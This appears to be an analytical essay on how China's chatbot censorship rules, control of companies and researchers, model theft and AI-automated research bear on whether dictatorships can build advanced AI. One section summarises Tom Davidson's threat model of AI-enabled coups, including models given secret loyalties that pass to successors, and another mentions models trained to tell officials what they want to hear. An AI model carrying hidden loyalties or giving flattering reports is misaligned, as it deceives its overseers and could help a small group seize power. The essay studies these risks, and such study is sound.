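China's rules for public chatbots took effect on 15 August 2023. Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that models must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Companies completed this process for 238 services in 2024. The rules do not cover models that a laboratory uses only for its own research.

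Developers comply in several ways. They leave forbidden sources out of the training data, train the model to decline a question or give the official answer, and add filters that check what users ask and what the model replies. A government technical standard of February 2024 gave them numerical targets:

- Developers should drop a data source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or harmful.
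- They should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions.
- The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list of forbidden ones.
- It should refuse no more than 5% of the questions on a list of acceptable ones, which includes questions about politics and history.

The last target stops developers from refusing everything that sounds political just to be safe. The regulator also checks compliance after launch. During a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that the company Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their filters.

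### Effects on political answers

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually in 100 separate conversations each. The table shows how often some of the models refused to answer when the questions were in Chinese.

| Model | Country | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% |
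| Llama 2 (uncensored version) | United States | 3% |
| GPT-4o | United States | 0% |

Many of the answers Chinese models did give were false. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

Regulation is the most likely cause of the difference. Weak technology cannot explain most of it, because the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. Censored training text also cannot explain most of it, because Chinese models refused nearly as often in English as in Chinese. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, came out before the rules took effect, although it might also have refused less because it came from a university.

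Most censorship is less obvious than a refusal. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek returned an error or an empty reply for only 12 of 646 sensitive topics. But DeepSeek's written reasoning often differed from its final answer, especially on questions about the government or with language that could mobilise people. Pan and Xu's refusal figure is much higher, partly because they also counted apologies as refusals.

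More capable models are not necessarily less censored. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), all six Chinese models failed a test on Taiwan. DeepSeek-R1 scored zero out of ten in Chinese, while an older DeepSeek model scored five. Ten questions are too few to measure small differences, but the results suggest that stronger reasoning does not undo censorship.

Western models also avoid some political topics. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) found some censorship in all the Western, Chinese and Russian models it tested, mostly tailored to each company's home audience. Osmonbekov also describes tests by Meta's Oversight Board of ten models, nearly all American. On average the models refused 34% of requests to criticise governments in countries with strict speech laws and 14% in freer countries.

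### Effects on unrelated ability

For the race to the frontier, it matters more whether censorship makes a model worse at mathematics, science or programming. The best-known evidence that it does comes from the security company CrowdStrike. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* says DeepSeek-R1 is very capable at programming, but its code had security flaws in 19% of ordinary cases. When the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share with severe flaws rose to 27.2%, according to The Hacker News (2025).

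Lawfare suspects that CrowdStrike picked an especially bad example, because CrowdStrike gave this figure for one very specific scenario and not for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write unsafe code. A more plausible explanation is that the model learned negative associations with certain names, and that these also affected the code it wrote. Even if the effect is real, it applies only to requests that mention a sensitive subject, which very few programming tasks do.

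In February 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions that the original model avoided, and reported that its scores in mathematics and reasoning stayed about the same. So the censorship was not suppressing much ability. But retraining cannot restore whatever the model failed to learn because developers had removed text from its training data. To measure that loss, a laboratory would have to train two copies of a model from the start, one on censored data and one on uncensored data, and nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

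Censorship probably does little to hinder Chinese AI development. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* found that the best Chinese models were close behind ChatGPT on questions that did not trigger censorship, and Chinese models have since stayed within months of the frontier on tests of coding and science. Complying with censorship rules takes time and staff, but American companies also work to make their models refuse some requests, such as those for help with biological weapons.

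### Control of companies

Chinese technology companies have to worry about what the government might do to them. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Days later they stopped Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, from selling shares to the public, and Ma was not seen in public for about three months. Beraja and colleagues say the Communist Party detained him. In 2021 the government fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for abusing its market power.

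Ambitious founders might respond by keeping their companies small or starting them abroad. But Alibaba went on to build some of China's best AI models, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping invited its founder, Jack Ma, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting with business leaders. Beraja and colleagues suggest that a ruler who needs AI for political control has a reason to protect the companies that make it. The Soviet Communist Party similarly protected physicists whose work it needed, but it could withdraw that protection at any time.

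The government also tries to stop AI companies from leaving. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a company whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2026 that Chinese officials had barred two of the founders from leaving the country, and in April the government blocked the sale. This kept an American company from acquiring the technology, but it also gave other founders a reason to leave China earlier, before they have anything the government wants to keep.

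### Travel limits and where researchers work

In March 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that the American government might detain them. According to other reports, DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

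Travel limits probably do less damage than the isolation of scientists after 1914, because AI researchers can read new papers online the day they appear. But American companies now publish few of their methods, so conversations with people who work there may matter more than they used to. A researcher abroad who expects the government to take their passport may also decide not to return.

Chinese researchers are important to AI in both countries, and the available counts measure different groups:

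| Group | Finding |
|---|---|
| Top AI researchers worldwide (MacroPolo) | 28% worked in China in 2022, up from 11% in 2019 |
| 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked in the United States in 2019 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) | 87 were still at American institutions |
| About 200 authors of DeepSeek's main papers (Hoover Institution, 2025) | More than half had studied and worked only in China |
| The first 11 recruits that Meta named for its superintelligence laboratory in 2025 | Seven were born in China |
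| AI researchers and developers moving to the United States from all countries (Stanford AI Index, 2026) | Down 89% since 2017 |

China has therefore lost many of its best AI researchers but still built strong laboratories with people it trained at home. Most of the Chinese researchers already established in America have stayed, but the next generation may not follow them, partly because of American visa restrictions. These figures, like those for scientists in general, do not show how many people left China because of its politics.

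### The captive-mind argument

Some writers think political control harms the way researchers think, and that this is a deeper problem than lost staff or censored data. The Daily Economy's *China's AI Paradox* borrows the phrase "captive mind" from the Polish poet Czesław Miłosz, who wrote about intellectuals under communism. It argues that great advances in AI come from people who question everything, and that nobody can do that in the laboratory while being obedient everywhere else. It concludes that researchers who learn to avoid dangerous thoughts about politics will eventually avoid bold thoughts about AI as well.

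The article attributes China's success so far to "borrowed freedom". Chinese students learned independent habits at Western universities. Many then worked at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, which opened in 1998 and had unusual autonomy. But the transformer, diffusion models (which generate images) and deep reinforcement learning all came from elsewhere, which the article presents as a sign that China can adapt and improve ideas but seldom originate them.

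The history of physics counts against the claim that political obedience spreads to scientific work. Lev Landau was as independent in politics as in physics, yet he did his prize-winning work under Stalin. Researchers can apparently keep a fear of politics from affecting their scientific judgement, at least when the state doesn't interfere with their theories.

The list of inventions is also selective. In 2015 four researchers at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory published residual networks, a design in which each layer of a network adds a correction to what it receives instead of replacing it. This made it possible to train networks with over a hundred layers, and transformers rely on the same idea. A defender of the argument could fairly say that these researchers benefited from American freedom, since the laboratory belonged to an American company. DeepSeek is harder to explain that way,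 because most of its researchers never studied or worked abroad.

Free countries rarely produce ideas as important as the transformer either. Most such ideas have come from a few rich laboratories in the United States, Canada and Britain, while France, Japan and South Korea have contributed much less. Once a country has some minimum of political freedom, money and a concentration of talented people may matter more than further freedom. The article also says that a country can benefit from other countries' freedom for decades, which makes its prediction almost impossible to test in time to be useful.

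In December 2019, after Fudan University in Shanghai removed "freedom of thought" from its charter, Mind Matters' *Can a Totalitarian State Advance AI?* predicted that Chinese influence would spread AI surveillance but not "groundbreaking new AI ideas". Its evidence was mostly anecdotal, including one contact's remark that mainland students were "walking robots". It added that totalitarianism could prolong an AI winter (a period when progress and funding dry up) if one was coming.

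The forecast was right about surveillance, which Chinese companies have exported to many countries. No AI winter came. The forecast did not define "groundbreaking", so whether it was right about ideas depends on what the word means. It was wrong if useful original work counts, since Western laboratories have since adopted several Chinese methods. If only a new kind of model counts, it has held so far, but such inventions are rare and only seven years have passed. The forecast was also about totalitarian states, and China in 2019 controlled its scientists' lives far less than it had under Mao.

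## Inheritance, theft and automated research as routes to advanced AI

Even if political control keeps researchers from having bold new ideas, a repressive government could still get advanced AI by taking over a country that already has it, stealing or imitating another country's work, or using AI systems to do the research.

### Taking over a country that leads in AI

Hitler's government inherited some of the world's best universities in 1933. American companies now make almost all of the ten highest-ranked AI models, so a dictatorship that arose in the United States would start with better AI than China has. V-Dem still classes the United States as a democracy, but the country's score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell sharply in a single year, which suggests that political institutions can change much faster than laboratories.

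AI might also help someone seize power. In *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), the researcher Tom Davidson argues that advanced AI could remove an old check on would-be dictators, their need for other people's cooperation. In August 1991, for example, a coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev failed partly because a special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. AI systems that could fight and run an economy would make such refusals matter less. Davidson describes several ways this could happen:

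- Plotters could use AI to turn an existing army against the government.
- A private group could build its own AI-controlled armed force.
- An elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on executive power.

The elected leader is closest to the German case, since Hitler became chancellor legally. Davidson also warns that developers could give a model a secret loyalty to one person, which others would struggle to detect. If that model helped to train its successors, it might pass the loyalty on. None of this has happened yet, and today's AI cannot replace an army. But Davidson counts rapid progress and automated AI research among the risk factors, so the danger may be greatest in whichever country is ahead.

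An inherited lead in AI would probably run out faster than Germany's lead in science did. If a new regime's laboratories stopped improving their models, a rival five months behind, as Kimi K3 was at its release, would catch up in five months. If they continued at half the rival's pace, catching up would take ten months. By contrast, German engineers trained before 1933 were still producing new weapons a decade later.

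The regime would inherit data centres and chip designs as well as people. Waldinger found that German departments suffered much more from losing scientists than from losing buildings, but the same may not be true of AI, where research needs so much compute. The regime could also keep the American export controls that hold back Chinese laboratories. It would still need foreign suppliers, because factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips with Dutch machines.

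Researchers could try to leave, as the physicists dismissed in 1933 did, but it would be harder for them. A theoretical physicist needed little more than a desk and a job offer, while an AI researcher needs many thousands of chips, which few countries other than the United States and China can offer. The government could also stop important staff at the border, as Chinese officials did with the founders of Manus. Many researchers at American laboratories were born abroad, so they would have somewhere to go, and a strong reason to leave if the regime turned against immigrants. The German record suggests that most of the others would stay and keep working.

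A regime that took power today would inherit models that still need human researchers to improve them, so it would have reason to fear those researchers emigrating. It would have much less to fear if it took power after AI systems could improve themselves.

### Stealing models and methods

A language model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them has a working model without paying to train it, and the files fit on a few portable disks. There seems to be no confirmed public case of a government stealing the weights of a leading American model, although a successful theft might well stay secret. In 2024 the research organisation RAND listed 38 kinds of attack that could expose a model's weights.

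The known cases mostly involve other secrets. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with two Chinese companies. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and copied staff discussions about its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and the company did not think a foreign government was involved.

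Methods may be more useful to a thief than a model's weights, because a stolen model soon goes out of date. Spying saved the Soviet Union two or three years on the atomic bomb, whose design hardly changed in that time. A stolen AI model could close the gap with the leader for perhaps half a year, after which the thief would need either another theft or the knowledge to train a better model. When the independent evaluator METR prepared its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

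Using stolen information takes skilled engineers and many chips, so theft would help China much more than North Korea. Distillation doesn't require a break-in, but it has similar limits.

### What a short lead is worth

A country that is a year behind can still develop advanced AI. The essay *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* uses this point against people who want the United States to race China to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. If the United States won by a year or two, other governments would know that AGI is possible, know more about how to build it, and have an urgent reason to borrow or steal what they lacked. According to the essay, the United States would have millions of AI systems in the meantime, and could hack Chinese laboratories, seek international approval for air strikes on them, share the technology, or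 simply enjoy a year of rapid economic growth. The essay expresses doubt that supporters of a race have chosen any of these plans, or that a government would carry out the more drastic ones.

The atomic bomb is a good precedent. The United States had a monopoly on it for four years, and the mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union before the monopoly ended. The American government did not attack, and the Soviet Union got its own bomb.

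A late start would keep a repressive state from ever having advanced AI only if whoever was ahead used that lead to stop everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a country with a breakthrough in AI might be able to subjugate the rest of the world. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), that modern communications made it highly implausible that a country could keep a monopoly on the breakthrough long enough to do so. DeepSeek followed OpenAI's first reasoning models quickly, which supports Caplan's argument.

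But people still did most of the research then. Qi argues that a lead could start to compound, because a company's best model is also its best tool for building the next one. The lead would grow faster if American companies also managed to block distillation. Qi adds that there is not yet enough evidence of a lasting difference in speed.

If both sides improve at steady rates, the follower's delay changes each year by:

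extra delay in months = 12 × (1 − follower's pace / leader's pace)

If the leader improved 1.9 times as fast as the follower, a follower that started five months behind would be almost 11 months behind after a year and more than 16 after two. The 1.9 figure is METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models now improve than they used to. If the follower sped up by the same factor, the delay would stay at five months. Chinese companies' delay on Epoch AI's index shrank between April and July 2026, although Anthropic's faster progress had begun the previous October.

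Even a delay of 16 months would not be decisive by itself. China has nuclear weapons and could threaten to retaliate against an attack on its data centres. The leader in AI would need a system that could overcome that threat, which is far harder than building one that gets the top score on a benchmark.

### How much research AI already does

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, a figure that Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The figure was under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this as one of the figures that laboratories should publish, along with how well people oversee AI agents and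 how laboratories divide their compute.

Claude has also become better at deciding what to do next, which is a large part of a researcher's job. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic tested this at difficult points in real research sessions, and Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

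The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks. They interviewed employees about 15 times and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| Pace since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 times as fast |
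| 95% margin of error | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Pace when models from all developers are included | 1.4 times as fast |
| Share of the speed-up due to AI | perhaps 80%, a guess |

The figure of 1.4 may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. It may also mean that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

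The share of work that Claude leads is too small to produce such a speed-up by itself. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be 1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. If AI accounts for most of Anthropic's acceleration, it must also be speeding up the work that people lead.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's report as a sign that fully automated AI improvement could be less than a year away, noting that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further. The forecast is a simple extrapolation from about a year of data at one company, and Mowshowitz acknowledges that it could be wrong.

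Google DeepMind was more cautious in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which found no significant acceleration in the laboratory's progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google attributed the new model's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment. A month later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The accounts may differ partly because AI can help a company release models more often without making it improve faster over a whole year. The report is stronger evidence than Kavukcuoglu's interview because it relies on measurements.

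### Research without free scientists

If AI systems did most research, a dictatorship could avoid some of the harm it does to science now. A laboratory could run as many copies of a model as its chips allowed, even if the government had expelled scientists. Unlike human researchers, models do not emigrate and cannot be intimidated through threats to their families. Academic freedom matters mainly because people do the research, so even if every past dictatorship produced weaker science, we may be able to infer little about a future one.

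However, somebody has to check whether the AI's ideas are right. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, identifies checking AI-generated ideas as the new bottleneck in science. A government that punishes bad news will be poor at this. Better hypotheses about wheat would not have helped Soviet farms while Stalin accepted Lysenko's promises and officials hid poor harvests. A regime could make the problem worse by training its models to report what officials want to hear.

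This objection is strong for medicine, farming and economics, where results can take years and may embarrass someone powerful. It is weaker for AI development, where researchers can often learn within days whether a new training method raises a model's scores, and no minister's reputation depends on the result. A regime could therefore automate AI research successfully and still produce poor research in economics.

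A regime also needs a strong AI system to begin with. In July 2026, Kimi K3 was at about the level the American trend had reached in February, when Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research. If Chinese laboratories stayed five months behind, their models could lead about a quarter of such research early in 2027. That date is very rough, because Anthropic may use stronger models internally than it releases, and the Chinese lag seems to have grown since the summer.

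Automated researchers need chips that could otherwise run experiments or serve paying customers. For China, automation might replace a shortage of free-thinking scientists with a shortage of compute, in which case export controls on chips would hold it back more than censorship does. Open-weight models would help smaller dictatorships catch up but would not give them a lead, because everyone else can use the same models.

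### Dictatorship without freer rivals

If weak science makes dictatorships fall behind, it may also help to end them. In Caplan's account of why the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last, Nazi Germany lost a war, while the Soviet Union and China softened after Stalin and Mao died because new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth for total control. Popular anger over economic failure does not explain the timing, since Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people.

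Caplan thinks the example of freer countries was probably the main reason these leaders changed their minds. People there were visibly richer and happier, and senior officials were especially likely to see this for themselves. In 1978, for example, China's new leader Deng Xiaoping visited Japan and rode its high-speed train shortly before he began his economic reforms.

A totalitarian government can protect its future leaders from such influences by closing its borders, as North Korea has. But it then loses access to foreign ideas, and Caplan expects it to fall so far behind that other countries could eventually remove it at little risk. Ordinary authoritarian governments face less of this tradeoff, because many offer their people a reasonable life and can safely allow contact with the outside world. China today is more like these governments than like Mao's China, so comparison with freer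 countries may put little pressure on its leaders.

Under a single totalitarian world government, this pressure would disappear. Officials would have no freer country to envy, and no rival could overtake the regime or invade it, so science could stagnate without endangering the rulers. Caplan quotes the torturer in George Orwell's novel *1984*, who predicts the same: "When we are omnipotent we shall have no more need of science." Caplan thinks stagnation would even help the rulers, because a ban on all change is easier to enforce than a ban on only the dangerous changes.

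Emigration would stop helping too under a world dictatorship. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* points out that people harmed by a world government could not move away from it. Physicists who fled Hitler strengthened his enemies, but scientists under a world dictatorship would have no rival state to flee to.

The idea that repression ruins science is therefore reassuring only while freer countries exist. Technological backwardness makes a dictatorship less able to conquer its neighbours but does not free the people already under its rule. If a regime used AI to gain control of the world, it could then let research decline and keep only the technology it needed to stay in power.

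Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last at least another 1,000. His estimate rises to 25% if the number of countries falls to one, and drops to 0.1% if the number does not fall. These figures imply that he gave a single world state at most a 20% chance, since 20% of 25% is already 5%. Caplan admits that the figures involve guesswork. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk of perpetual totalitarianism is much lower than 5%, partly because most long-lasting regimes would still end eventually. The estimates differ partly because of definitions, since a regime that fell after 1,500 years would count for Caplan but would not be perpetual. A later 80,000 Hours overview, *Stable totalitarianism*, adds that a stable totalitarian regime would have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself, which would take several unlikely steps.

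The historical evidence for Caplan's theory is thin. Caplan himself notes that the Soviet bloc's collapse was so interconnected that it basically counts as one case. Leaders may also soften for reasons that have nothing to do with foreigners. Deng had suffered in Mao's purges and would have had good reason to end them even if Japan had been poor.

Caplan thought the real danger to these regimes came from secret sceptics inside the party, so he did not expect better surveillance to make them last much longer. He worried more about technologies that could solve the succession problem, such as brain scans that expose doubters or drugs that keep a dictator alive. AI could also solve it if a ruler trained it to enforce fixed goals after his death, and exposure to a richer country would not change those goals.

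A stagnant world dictatorship would still have weaknesses. People in totalitarian states are afraid to report looming disasters, and Caplan gives the example of Stalin, who ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A world government that had given up research and punished bad news might fail to stop a new disease or a collapse in food production. Such a disaster could break its control over some regions, but could also kill much of the population.
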